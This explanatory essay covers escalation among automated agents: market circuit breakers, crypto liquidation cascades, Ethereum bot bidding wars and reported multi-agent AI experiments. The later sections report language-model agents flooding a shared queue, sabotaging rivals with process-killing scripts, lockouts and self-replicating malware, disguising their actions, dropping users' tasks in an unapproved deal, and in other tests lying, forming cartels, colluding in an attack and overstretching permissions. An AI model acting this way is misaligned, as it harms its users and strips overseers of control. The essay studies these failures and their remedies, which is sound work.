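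All three funds held essentially the same shares, so the value of those shares does not explain the third fund's trouble. The halts may have driven traders away, or a shortage of traders may have caused the halts. Cornerstone described its work as exploratory and did not try to separate these explanations. Trading in one fund in its wider sample paused 11 times that day, so a five-minute pause evidently did not always bring back enough buyers.

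The exchanges then changed how trading restarts after a pause. Previously, other venues could resume after ten minutes even if the main exchange had not set a reopening price. In *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Twelfth Amendment* (Federal Register, 2017), the SEC approved a rule that makes other venues wait for the main exchange unless a technical fault prevents it from reopening. The rule also bars trading from resuming without price bands. The exchanges expected this to reduce repeated pauses.

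### Sterling, 7 October 2016

Sterling crashed just after midnight in London on 7 October 2016, when few people were trading it. BIS's *The sterling ‘flash event’ of 7 October 2016* (2017), a report by a committee of central banks, gives the prices on Reuters, one of the main trading platforms:

| Time in London | Dollars per pound | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 00:07:03 | 1.26 | Heavy selling begins |
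| 00:07:15 | 1.24 | CME pauses sterling futures for ten seconds |
| 00:07:34 | 1.20 | Buy orders run out on several platforms |
| 00:07:41 | 1.1491 | Lowest trade on Reuters |
| 00:08 to 00:09 | 1.20 to 1.22 | Partial recovery |
| 00:20 | about 1.23 | Price settles |

The fall of almost 9 per cent took 38 seconds. A newspaper report that the French president was demanding tough Brexit talks appeared ten seconds after the selling began, so it cannot have started the fall.

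Much of the selling probably came from a feedback loop in which falling prices triggered more sales. Banks with certain positions in currency options had to sell more sterling as it fell, to keep their exposure balanced, and the fall also triggered investors' stop-loss orders. BIS estimates that these two sources could have required sales of up to £3.5 billion as sterling fell. Just over £2 billion changed hands on Reuters and CME in the ten minutes around the crash, so banks and investors probably did not make all of those sales. The potential sales levelled off at about the price where sterling hit bottom, so the loop may have stopped because there were no new sellers left.

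CME's circuit breaker may have worsened sterling's fall. Many automated market makers used CME's futures price to check their own sterling prices and used the futures to hedge. During the ten-second pause they could do neither, and more than four-fifths of the fall came in the 26 seconds after the pause began. Four seconds after trading resumed, futures reached their daily floor of about 1.22 and could not trade any lower, while sterling kept falling elsewhere. CME later halted futures trading for two minutes and, shortly after it reopened, for another ten seconds.

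The timing doesn't prove that the pause scared off market makers, because the rapid fall that triggered it could also have done so. BIS says it cannot separate the two effects.

Trading firms also had their own circuit breakers. When prices became erratic or losses reached a limit, many programs stopped offering to trade for two to thirty minutes, and many needed a manager's approval to restart. These pauses protected each firm, but together they removed buyers who might have slowed the fall. A halt on a single exchange stops sellers as well as buyers, but here many sellers could continue after some of the buyers had left.

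### How forced sales cascade

In October 2025 a much larger crash hit the market for cryptocurrency futures, where exchanges' rules force sales when prices fall. Most of this trading uses perpetual futures, contracts that follow the price of a coin and never expire. A trader puts down a deposit and takes a position worth several times as much. *Autodeleveraging* (2025) gives an example in which a fall of roughly 10 per cent wipes out the $1,000 backing a trader's position of about $10,000.

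In a forced liquidation, the exchange closes a borrower's position before the deposit runs out, so that the exchange isn't left with the loss. Suppose bad news lowers a coin's price from $100 to $92, the first borrower's limit, and the exchange sells that borrower's position. The sale pushes the price down to $90.80. That is below a second borrower's limit of $91, so the exchange sells that position too, and the price falls to $89.60, below a third borrower's limit of $90.

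If each sale had lowered the price by only $0.80, the first would have left it at $91.20 and the second borrower would have kept the position. What matters is the size of each sale's effect compared with the spacing of the borrowers' limits. If there are n positions for each dollar of price, and selling one lowers the price by d dollars, the loop gain is

g = n · d

Here n is 1, so the gain is 1.2 in the first case and 0.8 in the second. A gain of 0.8 can still do great damage if outside selling continues. At that gain, selling that would have lowered the price by $4 on its own lowers it by about $20, because the total is 4/(1 − 0.8).

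Sometimes the price falls too fast for the exchange to sell in time. If it drops 15 per cent at once, the borrower with $1,000 behind a $10,000 position has lost $1,500. A trader on the other side of the contract is owed that amount, but the borrower put up only $1,000. Exchanges usually cover the gap from a reserve. When the reserve is not enough, they use automatic deleveraging, which closes the winning trader's position early at a less favourable price. In this case the winner would receive $1,000 instead of $1,500.

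Automatic deleveraging can interrupt the cascade because the exchange cancels a losing position against an opposite, winning one without selling anything on the open market. But it may start another cascade, because a trader who held the winning position to offset a loss elsewhere no longer has that protection and may have to sell.

### The crypto cascade of 10 and 11 October 2025

A surprise US announcement of tariffs on Chinese imports triggered the crash. According to *Explainable Patterns in Cryptocurrency Microstructure* (2026), exchanges liquidated over $19 billion of positions within 24 hours, a record. On Hyperliquid, an exchange that publishes its liquidation rules and trading record, automatic deleveraging closed positions worth about $2.05 billion that day. *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026) places the main episode in a five-minute window from 21:16 UTC and identifies three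 waves. The largest, at $387 million, mostly affected major coins such as bitcoin and ether.

Researchers agree more on the size of the cascade than on how far it fed itself. *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade* (2026) calls the process "subcritical branching" in its subtitle, meaning that each event sets off fewer than one further event on average. If that is right, forced sales greatly amplified the tariff shock but did not form a runaway loop on their own, because they would have died out without other selling. Market makers who withdrew could have made the whole system amplify the shock more than forced sales alone did.

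The study also looked for critical slowing down, a warning sign in which prices take longer to recover from small disturbances as a system nears a tipping point. Prices did not show it before October 2025 or before a tariff-related cascade that February, but they did show signs of growing instability before the April 2025 cascade, which also followed tariff news. An exchange therefore could not rely on this signal to decide when to intervene.

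The data are too patchy to measure the gain across many crashes. The Hyperliquid trading log used in the study begins in May 2025, so October is the only one of the study's seven cascades in which the researchers could measure forced sales directly. Each sale appears twice in the log, once for each side of the trade, so counting every entry would double the total. *Where does the criticality live?* (2026) uses records from Binance, another large exchange, which no longer publishes its files of individual liquidations. The paper measures stress during the day using the number of open positions and the balance of buying and selling, which show the effects of forced sales but not the sales themselves.

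### Warnings about trading by more autonomous AI

Stop-loss orders, option hedges and liquidation limits can all produce a cascade even if none of the programs involved can learn. Warnings about autonomous AI in markets concern possible future events. In an April 2025 report on AI in the financial system, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that firms using similar models might take similar positions and sell together under stress. It also said a model might learn that market stress is profitable and act to make it more likely.

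Price bands would restrain such a program as much as they would a simple one, because they depend only on prices. But a program could profit from swings of 3 or 4 per cent without triggering a pause in a large company's shares.

### When a halt can work

A pause in US shares applies to every exchange and every dealer trading off-exchange, so sellers cannot move elsewhere. Nobody could pause all trading in sterling, because CME and Reuters each handled only about 5 to 10 per cent of normal trading and the rest was spread over other platforms and private deals between banks. Opposing armies also have no common authority that could order both sides to pause.

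Whoever has the authority to intervene also needs a limit that can be checked soon enough to act on. Prices are unusually well suited to this, but the failure of the market-wide breaker in 2015 shows that even a precise threshold is useless when compared with an out-of-date figure.

A trading halt must also leave people no worse off than continued trading would. An investor who cannot sell a share for five minutes still owns it. Halts are riskier on an exchange where many traders use borrowed money, because prices may keep falling elsewhere until the traders' deposits no longer cover their losses. *Autodeleveraging as Online Learning* (2026) points out that crypto exchanges often cannot recover such losses from traders later, so their rules have to restore solvency immediately. A long halt while prices are falling could therefore cause a crypto exchange to fail.

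## Bots competing for a place in a queue

In both the textbook spiral and the Flash Crash, an owner had left out a price limit. Bots competing for an earlier place in a queue can escalate without such an oversight. Each can follow a rule that makes sense for its owner while their combined bids or requests grow far beyond what any of them needs.

The best-documented contests took place on Ethereum, a public network that records payments and runs small programs called smart contracts. In 2019 most Ethereum transactions first went into a public waiting list. Miners, the operators who then maintained the record, gathered transactions from the list into a block about every 15 seconds and chose their order, usually putting the highest-paying ones first.

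### Why an earlier place is worth money

On 15 November 2018, someone on the TokenStore exchange offered to buy an obscure currency, Free Coin, at ten times the market rate, probably because of a typing error. Anyone who bought the coins from another seller and sold them to this buyer could gain about 0.79 ether (Ethereum's currency), or $267. A smart contract could make both trades in one transaction and cancel both if either failed. The first such transaction in the block would take the whole gain, and later ones would fail.

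Daian, Goldfeder and colleagues (2019), in *Flash Boys 2.0*, recorded two bots competing for this gain in what they call a priority gas auction. "Gas" is Ethereum's unit of computation. A sender offers a price per unit, in billionths of an ether (gwei), and can raise the offer by sending the transaction again at a higher price. Bot A made 42 bids in 13.4 seconds and bot B made 43 in 12.1 seconds, including these:

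| Seconds elapsed | Bot A's bid (gwei) | Bot B's bid (gwei) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000 | 25.10 | |
| 1.593 | | 25.00 |
| 1.624 | | 28.75 |
| 1.679 | 28.81 | |
| 4.949 | 134.02 | |
| 5.599 | | 133.76 |
| 13.416 | 7,716.48 | |
| 13.462 | | 7,701.08 |
| 13.759 | | 8,856.24 |

The miner's block contained A's bid of 134.02 and B's of 133.76. Bids made after these arrived too late to count. A paid $5.13 in fees and took the gain. B's transaction failed, but B still paid the miner about $1.50 for the computation the transaction had used, which was about 30 per cent as much as A's.

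Each of B's bids in the table is 25 times a whole-number power of 1.15, so B apparently raised its own bid by 15 per cent every time.

### What changes when losers pay

Suppose two bots compete for a prize worth 1 unit, and each starts by offering a fee of 0.01. Ethereum's most common software passed on a new bid only if it was at least 12.5 per cent above the same sender's last one. After n minimum raises, a bot's fee is

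0.01 × 1.125^n

The bid reaches 0.99 after 39 raises, and one more would take it to 1.11. If losers pay nothing, the bot should stop at 0.99, because winning at 1.11 would lose it 0.11.

The economist Martin Shubik's *The Dollar Auction game* (1971) describes an auction in which the highest bidder wins a dollar, but the second-highest bidder must also pay their own bid. Conversable Economist's *Martin Shubik's Dollar Auction Game* (2011) gives the example of someone who has bid 95 cents when a rival bids $1. Quitting loses 95 cents, whereas winning at $1.05 loses only 5 cents, so the bidder goes on. The rival then faces the same choice. Shubik, who played the game at parties, wrote that total payments of three to five dollars were not uncommon.

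Ethereum's losers paid part of their bid. Daian and colleagues point out that a bot should never bid more than the prize plus what it would pay for losing. If a loser pays a share s of its last bid b, another minimum raise can be worthwhile only when

1.125 · b ≤ 1 + s · b

For bots that start at 0.01, this gives the following limits:

| Share of the bid a loser pays | Worthwhile raises | Highest fee |
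|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 39 | 0.99 |
| 30 per cent | 41 | 1.25 |
| All of it | 57 | 8.24 |

These are upper limits, since a raise pays off only if the rival then gives up or the block arrives. Two bidders who foresee the whole contest might never start it. *Multilateral Deescalation in the Dollar Auction* (Ødegaard and Zheng, 2017) proves that if no bidder could do better by changing only their own strategy (an equilibrium), the auctioneer can't expect to collect more than the prize is worth. Two bidders can still use up everything they stood to gain, but if a third keeps overtaking the leaders, all three can keep some of it.

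Bidding in the Free Coin contest did pass the value of the prize. If B had won with its last bid and needed as much computation as A, it would have paid 1.00 ether to gain 0.79, losing 0.21. But losing at its previous bid would have cost it 0.26. By Shubik's logic, the last raise made sense and another would not have, although B was probably just following its 15 per cent rule.

### Why most contests ended cheaply

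The loop gain in these auctions was above one because each bot answered a higher bid with a still higher one. The bidding stopped when the next block arrived, at a random moment. If the average wait is 15 seconds, the chance that no block arrives within t seconds is e^(−t/15). At the pace of the Free Coin contest, 39 raises take nearly 13 seconds, so the fee would climb from 0.01 to 0.99 before the block arrived in about 43 per cent of contests. In the rest, the winner would pay less than 0.99, often much less.

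Bots that raise their bids more slowly keep more of the prize. Daian and colleagues modelled two bots that take turns to make the minimum raise at fixed intervals. If one bids early or too high, the other immediately bids enough to make the contest unprofitable. With turns 0.4 seconds apart, the average in their data, neither bot gains by breaking the pattern. Each bot raises its bid every 0.8 seconds, and the chance that the bidding reaches 0.99 before the block arrives drops to about one in eight.

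Over time, real bots moved towards small raises, typically settling at 12.5 and 15 per cent. Daian and colleagues read this as a drift towards imperfect cooperation. The evidence is suggestive at best, because a bot designed only to outbid its rival as cheaply as possible would also make small raises.

Some bots raised their bids on a fixed schedule and ignored their rivals. This can work better than responding to each rival bid if bots learn of bids after a long delay, because a bot that waits to see its rival's last bid is always behind.

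Across 138,948 of these trades, including many with no rival, the median winner kept 65 per cent of the revenue. In contested auctions, winners kept most of the gain on average, though some made nothing or lost money. These figures overstate the bots' profits because they leave out the fees for failed attempts.

### The move to private channels

In January 2021 a project called Flashbots opened a private route from bots to miners. *A Flash(bot) in the Pan* (Weintraub, Ferreira Torres and colleagues, 2022) describes how it works. A bot sends a bundle of transactions with a payment for the miner, and rival bots cannot see the bundle. The miner picks the most profitable bundles and must either run all the transactions in a bundle in order or leave the whole bundle out. By May 2021, miners with 97.6 per cent of the network's computing power had joined.

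*Blockspace Under Pressure* (Wang, Saraf and colleagues, 2026) reports that most losing bids on Ethereum now drop out before they run. Losing therefore costs little or nothing, and bots have no lost fees to try to recover.

The bot owners did not keep the savings. Daian and colleagues had predicted that bots in a sealed auction would bid close to the full value of the opportunity, because they cannot start low and hope for an early block. Consistent with this, Weintraub and colleagues found that large miners were earning more than twice as much from these opportunities as before Flashbots, while the bot owners' share had shrunk.

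### Bots that crowd cheaper networks

Much trading has since moved to networks such as Base and Optimism, which process transactions themselves and periodically record the results on Ethereum. Their fees are low, and a new block appears about every two seconds. They have no public waiting list, so a bot cannot see a pending trade and bid for the place behind it. Instead, it sends a stream of transactions that check for a price difference when they run and usually do nothing if there is none.

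*Optimistic MEV in Ethereum Layer 2s* (Solmaz, Heimbach and colleagues, 2025) measured this traffic in the first quarter of 2025. Bots looking for price differences used 51 per cent of all computation on Base and 55 per cent on Optimism, but paid less than a quarter of the fees. Over a longer period, only 6.3 per cent of their attempts on Base and 12 per cent on Optimism led to a trade, compared with 95.8 per cent on Ethereum itself.

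Pahari, Messias and Ferreira Torres (2026), in *There Will Be Spam*, used a broader measure, counting transactions that could be removed from the record without changing anything except the fees paid. From September 2023 to July 2025, these made up 24 per cent of transactions on Optimism and 37 per cent on Base. Speculative bots sent 57 per cent of them on Optimism and 68 per cent on Base. Much of the rest came from sources such as phishing and ordinary trades that failed.

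Pahari and colleagues found that this kind of speculation lost money on average after they deducted the cost of the attempts that did nothing. *SoK* (2026), a survey of such trading, describes speculative price-difference trades as the more profitable kind on average, so whether the speculation makes money may depend on which costs are counted.

A simplified version of Wang and colleagues' model explains why low fees attract so many attempts. Anyone can run a bot, so new attempts keep arriving until the total spent on fees roughly equals the total available gain. If a block offers gains worth r and each attempt costs c, the number of attempts is about

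N = r / c

With $10 to gain and a fee of one cent, bots make about 1,000 attempts. If the fee falls to a tenth of a cent, they make 10,000. They spend $10 either way, but the network has to process ten times as many transactions.

The record from Base broadly fits this pattern. After an upgrade cut fees in March 2024 and Base expanded its capacity, computation by speculative bots grew 184-fold by June 2025, compared with 11.4-fold for everything else. Base later raised its minimum fee in steps, and the bots' computation fell by 28 per cent between October 2025 and February 2026. Wang and colleagues caution that other changes may have contributed.

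Unlike the bidding contests, this traffic eventually settles at a level, because each extra attempt lowers the expected return on the others and discourages further entry. That level can still be expensive for people who never traded against a bot. Several services that index transactions, including Etherscan, stopped offering free automated access to Base's data because of the cost of handling so many transactions.

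### Anthropic's job queue

In the August 2026 post that describes its pricing game, Anthropic also reports an experiment in which language-model agents managed job queues for a system with limited bandwidth. With no other way to coordinate, the agents soon set up background programs that sent requests 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs, about one for every 20,500 requests.

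An agent can get more slots by sending requests more often than its competitors. Suppose ten agents each send one request a second, and any free slot goes to the next request that arrives. Each agent gets a tenth of the slots. If one of them starts sending 30 requests a second, its share rises to 30/39, or 77 per cent. If all ten do so, each gets a tenth again, but the system receives 300 requests a second instead of 10. An agent that then returned to one request a second would get less than half a per cent of the slots.

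The flood of requests can also reduce the number of slots. Say the system can do 400 units of work a second, and that reading a request takes 1 unit and running a job takes 40. It can run almost ten jobs a second when 10 requests arrive each second, but only two or three when 300 arrive.

Anthropic does not report how many agents took part, how long the run lasted or how many jobs an orderly queue would have completed, so the figure of 117 does not measure the damage. If the system had room for only 117 jobs, the agents wasted many requests but lost no work. Anthropic also does not say whether the agents raised their rates in response to one another, which would be escalation, or all started at a high rate.

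### Why identical agents make crowding worse

Anthropic linked collusion in its pricing game to the similarity between agents, which also appeared in other experiments. In one of these, 18 of 30 agents that started work at the same time gave their branch of the shared code the same name, "mvp-game-loop".

Such agreement is dangerous when agents share something limited. Suppose 100 agents share a system that can serve 60 at once, and each has a 50 per cent chance of trying to use it. Average demand is 50 whether or not they decide independently. If they do, more than 60 try less than 2 per cent of the time. But if they all reason the same way and so make the same choice, all 100 try half the time and none try the other half.

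Economists call this the El Farol problem, after a bar that is enjoyable only when it isn't too crowded. According to the research reviewed in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026), even simple agents can keep attendance close to capacity if their strategies differ, and this variety matters more than each agent's sophistication. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026) makes a related claim about language-model agents that compete for a resource without knowing its capacity or the number of competitors.

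A shared warning can also push similar agents in the same direction. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) reports this effect in a traffic game with a daily forecast. Agents that run on the same model may interpret the forecast the same way, so their seemingly separate decisions are linked.

The agents' similarity was probably not the root cause of the flooded queue, though. Ethereum's bots had different owners and different code, and they still bid against one another. Any agent gains by sending more requests if the system rewards it. But when agents are alike, they all discover the tactic at about the same time, so an operator has no early period in which to notice and stop a single program that is sending too many requests.

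### Whether a shared forum would help

Anthropic suggests that a central forum where agents could agree on rules and good practice might prevent such floods. It says the forum's success would depend on the agents' instructions and motivations, and on the underlying model's tendency to collaborate.

The ten agents above show why those conditions matter. They could agree on one request a second, but any agent that broke the agreement would still raise its share from 10 to 77 per cent. In the same post, Anthropic describes a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the others, although they all do better if nobody betrays anyone. The agents playing it could talk to one another, yet they all betrayed each other at the same time and lowered their total reward.

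In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) tested agents that shared resources such as a computing budget or the money for a group food order. In all four simulated settings, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. A designated leader and clearly stated priorities helped the agents that shared a computing budget. The agents ordering food did better when they had to read their messages before ordering, so they evidently did not always read them otherwise.

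The operator of a queue can also remove the reward for flooding. If each agent takes a numbered ticket and keeps its place, it gains nothing by asking again. A small charge for every request would also discourage repeated requests, as the minimum fee seems to have done on Base. Both remedies work even if the agents don't cooperate, but someone must control the queue to impose them.

### Accident or ordinary rivalry

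The Ethereum auctions look mostly like ordinary rivalry. The owners built their bots to outbid others, could know that losing would cost them something, and on average did well when they won. Both sides sometimes wasted money, but so can two shops that spend heavily on advertising against each other, and that doesn't make either contest an accident.

The case for calling this competition accidental conflict rests on the harm to other people. Daian and colleagues warned that the profits from reordering transactions could tempt miners to rewrite past blocks, which would undermine everyone's records. One block contained a trade that gained 101.6 ether, when the miner's standard reward was 3 ether. No bot owner chose to create that danger, and no one chose the total load on Base, though each owner knowingly added to it. These effects qualify if the definition includes harm to third parties that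 no one chose, but that definition would also cover most traffic jams.

The job queue is closer to an accident, because the agents' task was to get jobs through and beating other agents was only a means to that end. The researchers created the shortage and, in these runs, left the agents no other way to coordinate, so the result shows how such a flood can start but not how often it would. Unlike the coding agents that Anthropic gave incompatible goals, these agents got in one another's way without needing to attack anyone.

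## Coding agents given incompatible goals

In another experiment from the same August 2026 post, Anthropic gave three language-model agents contradictory orders for one shared program, so they could not all succeed. In the job queue, more bandwidth would have let every agent finish its work. The experiment with contradictory orders is the closest test so far of whether goal-directed agents escalate as simple programs do. Nobody had told these agents to fight, and they could negotiate, stop or ask for help, while the booksellers' scripts could only multiply a price.

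### Three agents and one program

Each run used three agents, all copies of the same Claude model, each on its own virtual machine. A fourth machine held an application's backend, the part that runs on a server, written in the programming language Python. Anthropic told one agent to rewrite the backend in Rust, another in Go and the third in TypeScript. At the start, none of them knew that the others existed. Anthropic watched each run for four hours and repeated the experiment 120 times for each model.

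The agents had administrator rights on the shared machine, so each could stop any program and change the permissions of the other agents' accounts. They had no built-in way to talk to one another, but they could leave messages in shared files.

Anthropic says a behaviour it saw in real deployment inspired the design. A critical blog post, *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), points out that Anthropic names no specific case. The experiment can therefore show how a conflict develops once agents have contradictory orders, but not how often they get such orders.

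### From overwritten work to sabotage

Only one version of the backend could replace the original, so an agent that installed its own version undid a rival's installation. An agent that did not know about the others saw only that its finished work had disappeared.

Every model Anthropic tested quickly assumed that the other agents were obstructing it on purpose, when the innocent explanation was that someone had given another agent a different order. That assumption affects which response looks reasonable. An engineer who thinks a colleague has different instructions will probably ask about them, while one who suspects sabotage will start locking things.

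The agents first protected their own work. Engineers often use a "watchdog", a small program that checks whether the right version is running and restores it if not. Two watchdogs set to restore different versions will undo each other's changes endlessly, as Mathbot and FrescoBot did on Wikipedia, but the conflict won't get worse.

The conflict escalated as the agents began attacking each other. They wrote scripts that repeatedly found and stopped rivals' programs, and disabled rivals' accounts on the shared machine. Some hid what they were doing or made it look like another agent's work. Anthropic describes the programs they deployed as "increasingly aggressive, self-replicating malware". But Anthropic reports only how the runs ended and does not measure the strength of each act, so nobody can calculate the loop's gain as Eisen did for the booksellers.

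Scripts also speed up the fight. A language-model agent needs time to read the situation and plan, but a script that checks for rivals every five seconds will check 2,880 times in four hours. The script also keeps running if the agent that wrote it changes course, so an agent that wants to end the fight has to remove its own scripts first.

Unlike the other attacks, revoking a rival's access leaves it unable to respond. All three agents had the same rights, so whichever used them first could win outright. In its written reasoning, one agent running on Mythos Preview described this step as "very aggressive, potentially harmful to real colleagues", and weighed that against an endless contest that would make the backend unusable. An agent that expects its rivals to reason the same way has another reason to revoke their access early.

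### How the runs ended

Anthropic sorted the endings into four kinds:

- **Force:** one agent shuts the others out by taking away their access.
- **Passivity:** all the agents but one refuse to go on.
- **Truce:** all three agree on a resolution, by standing down or in some other way.
- **Unsettled:** none of these happens within four hours.

Runs with the older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, mostly ended in force or did not settle. *When Agents Fight* (2026), a post by Hyrax, a company that sells code-checking software, reports that 61 per cent of the Sonnet 4.6 runs and 60 per cent of the Opus 4.6 runs ended in force. Anthropic's text does not give these figures, so Hyrax presumably read them off a chart. If they are right, about 73 of the 120 runs with Sonnet and 72 of the 120 with Opus ended in force.

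Mythos 5, the most capable model in the experiment, reached a truce in 98 per cent of its 120 runs. With that many runs, luck cannot explain the gap between Mythos 5 and the older models. If Anthropic repeated the experiment many more times, the rate would probably be between 93 and 99 per cent.

Newer models also settled sooner. Most runs with Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 ended within two hours, while Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 left dozens unresolved. Some of those might have settled if Anthropic had let them run longer.

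An unsettled run is probably the worst result for anyone who depends on the backend, because the running version may keep changing. Force at least leaves one version in place. The Mythos Preview agent made this argument for using force, and the same reasoning is why an agent can present a lockout as a service to everyone.

### Truces that followed a lockout

In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent won by force, then reversed the lockout and agreed to a truce. Anthropic counts these runs as truces, so the 98 per cent figure reflects how runs ended, not whether they included an attack.

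Accounts differ on how often Mythos models locked out the other agents before resolving the conflict. Anthropic writes in one place that they "often" did and in another that this happened in "some" runs. Hyrax makes a stronger claim, that the models "typically" attacked first. Without a count, it is unclear whether few or many of the truces followed a lockout.

Time to settlement is a poor measure of restraint for the same reason. A run with a lockout after 20 minutes and an apology after 40 would settle faster than one in which the agents spend an hour working out why their changes keep disappearing, then agree to stop without attacking anyone.

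Many truces involved a real change in behaviour. The agents recognised that their rivals had conflicting orders and were not hostile. They removed their own hostile programs and left apologies in files and in the notes attached to code changes. They also explained the conflict and asked for a person to step in. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote that its peers had "behaved with integrity" and that it had behaved badly.

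These agents had the same orders as before but a different explanation for the lost work, so the first, mistaken explanation may have caused much of the damage. Anthropic could test this by telling the agents at the start that others have different orders. If that prevented most of the sabotage, adding one sentence to the instructions would be a simple safeguard.

### A truce that decided which user would lose

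In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents agreed to compare how well the application performed in each language and keep the best version. The Rust agent expected Rust to win and described its own proposal as "self-serving but genuinely principled". It also reminded itself not to appear to be choosing measurements that favored Rust. The Go and TypeScript agents accepted the result and gave up the tasks their users had set.

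The three users' orders were incompatible, so no fair procedure could have satisfied all of them. *The Agents Called a Truce* objects that two of the orders were dropped in a deal that none of the users had approved. The objection is stronger when it is about who decided and by what standard. The agents chose a standard they could measure and did not ask which standard the users cared about. A company might choose TypeScript because its staff already know the language, for example, and a speed test would not measure that.

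The contest also favored the Rust agent, which had proposed it. Proposing a contest is much milder than revoking a rival's access, but the agent was still pursuing its original order, now by negotiation. Anthropic's results count the contest as a truce. They also count cases where all three agents stop and wait for a person, which, unlike the contest, leaves the choice of language to the users.

### Whether more capable models show more restraint

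Newer models settled more often, but Anthropic rejects the idea that agents become more restrained as they become more capable. It found that the Mythos models were not strictly better at breaking out of the conflict, and it warns that a more capable model can take forceful action more quickly.

Both observations can be true, because a more capable agent is better both at working out why its changes disappeared and at taking control of the machine. The amount of damage depends on whether it finds the cause before it takes control.

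Anthropic suspects that the older models failed because they did not consider the other agents' goals. Another experiment in the post, in which groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two job candidates, gives this some support. The facts known to all four agents favoured the wrong option, while facts known to only one agent favoured the right one. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly in about 85 per cent of 400 trials, compared with 17 to 36 per cent for the other models. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Mythos 5 did best both at using what other agents knew and at settling conflicts with them, but one model's results on two tests are weak evidence for a general explanation.

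Training may matter as much as capability. Anthropic's comparison cannot separate the two, because successive models differ in both. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (William Anderson, Cooperative AI Foundation, 2026) describes a case in which training seems to have been decisive. In Vending-Bench Arena, a simulated contest between businesses, Claude models lied, formed cartels and threatened rivals. Anthropic attributed this to training in business tasks and in resisting hostile agents. When Anthropic left that training out for Opus 4.8, the behaviour disappeared. This is better evidence about causes than a comparison of model generations, though other parts of the training may have changed too.

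Training agents to give way more readily can lead them to collude. In 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test coordinated an attack on the software company Hugging Face through channels their developers had not intended. At least one reasoned that it should continue because its peers were doing so. OpenAI believes that training agents as helpers under a coordinating agent made them more likely to defer to one another. Anderson concludes that developers have to guard against conflict and collusion at the same time, because a remedy for one can worsen the other.

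Anthropic's other tests of Mythos 5 are another reason to be cautious about the 98 per cent figure. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports pre-release tests, rates the model's general behaviour as about equal to Opus 4.8's. But Mythos 5 took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goal somewhat more often, though still only occasionally. In early use inside the company, it sometimes interpreted its permissions too liberally. The lockouts in the coding experiment may reflect the same fault, if agents treated having administrator rights as permission to use them against others. Anthropic's analysis of the model's internal activity also indicates that it sometimes registered an action as wrong while taking it. If so, teaching a model which actions are wrong will not always prevent them.

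### How much the set-up explains

The agents would have had no reason to fight over the backend if their orders had been compatible. In the same post, Anthropic describes 45 agents that searched 15 software projects for security flaws. They had identical instructions, shared a forum, and reviewed one another's findings. A group running on Mythos Preview found 266 flaws, and Anthropic reports no sabotage among its members.

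An engineer describes a similar arrangement on Anthropic's engineering blog. Several Claude agents worked on one program, and each claimed a task by creating a file named after it. If two agents claimed the same task, the version control software made the second choose another. Their changes often conflicted, but the agents resolved the conflicts. The engineer calls the project a very early prototype. In both examples the agents also had a way to coordinate, so their peaceful behavior cannot be attributed to compatible instructions alone.

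*The Agents Called a Truce* claims that contradictory orders and administrator rights rarely occur together in normal use, but offers no data. People do give contradictory orders by mistake, as with Cydebot and RussBot on Wikipedia. Broad permissions may be fairly common too. Hyrax cites a July 2026 survey by the news site VentureBeat in which 65 per cent of enterprises enforced limits on what their agents could do, so about a third did not. Neither fact shows how often the two conditions occur together.

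Narrower permissions would have made the conflict less severe but would not have ended it. An agent with no power over other accounts cannot lock anyone out, so hardly any run could have ended in force as Anthropic defines it. But the agents would still have needed permission to install their own versions, so they could have kept overwriting each other's. Some of the runs that ended in force might instead have remained unsettled.

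A person could have ended any run with one message, such as "We're using Go." Many agents asked for a person to intervene, but Anthropic does not describe anyone answering. The results therefore apply to agents that work unattended for hours. If someone checked on the agents every half-hour, a dispute might end within the first few overwritten versions.

The software could also call for that person automatically. *The Agents Called a Truce* recommends a halt that agents cannot override when they repeatedly overwrite one another's work or receive conflicting instructions. A simple version would freeze the backend if its programming language changed three times in an hour. Like a stock exchange's price bands, such a rule does not depend on the agents' judgement, so it would work even if each agent still believed that the others were saboteurs.

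Each run used three copies of the same Claude model. This may have made truces easier to reach, since a proposal acceptable to one copy will probably be acceptable to the others. The contest over languages might have failed if the Go agent had run on another developer's model. Mixing models could also reward aggression. If one agent usually seeks a truce after an hour and another usually locks out its rivals after half an hour, the second will tend to win. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more in their behavior than the ones it tested.

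Anthropic also has an interest in how its models appear. It chose the scenario and classified the outcomes, and *The Agents Called a Truce* notes that the company released no formal paper or code. Most of the findings are unflattering to Anthropic, so it is less likely to have shaped them to advertise its products. The 98 per cent truce rate is an exception because it is favourable, and other researchers cannot repeat the experiment exactly to check it.

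### Stanford's paired coding agents

Agents can also ruin one another's work when their instructions are compatible. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study from Stanford University and the software company SAP, tested this with 652 tasks based on 12 real software libraries. In each task, two agents had to add different features to the same code. The researchers had written solutions proving that the features could work together, but the agents usually had to edit overlapping parts of the code.

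The two agents worked in separate copies of the code and could message each other at any time. Each could take up to 100 actions. The researchers then merged the two sets of changes and ran tests for both features. A pair succeeded only if the merged code passed every test. For comparison, a single agent did both jobs.

Pairs of agents running on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in about 25 per cent of tasks, roughly half the rate of one agent working alone. These are 2025 models, and newer ones may do better.

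Adding more agents made matters worse. On 46 tasks that were evidently easier than average, Khatua and colleagues raised the number of agents from two to four. Some decline is inevitable, because there are more parts to get right. If each agent has the same independent chance p of completing its part, two agents succeed with probability p². The observed rate of 68.6 per cent gives a p of about 0.83, from which we can calculate what to expect from larger groups:

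| Agents | Expected success (pⁿ) | Observed success |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 68.6% | 68.6% |
| 3 | 56.8% | 46.5% |
| 4 | 47.1% | 30.0% |

Success fell faster than the number of parts alone would predict, so the agents probably interfered with one another more as the group grew. With so few tasks, chance could explain the gap between predicted and actual success for three agents, but it is a less likely explanation for four.

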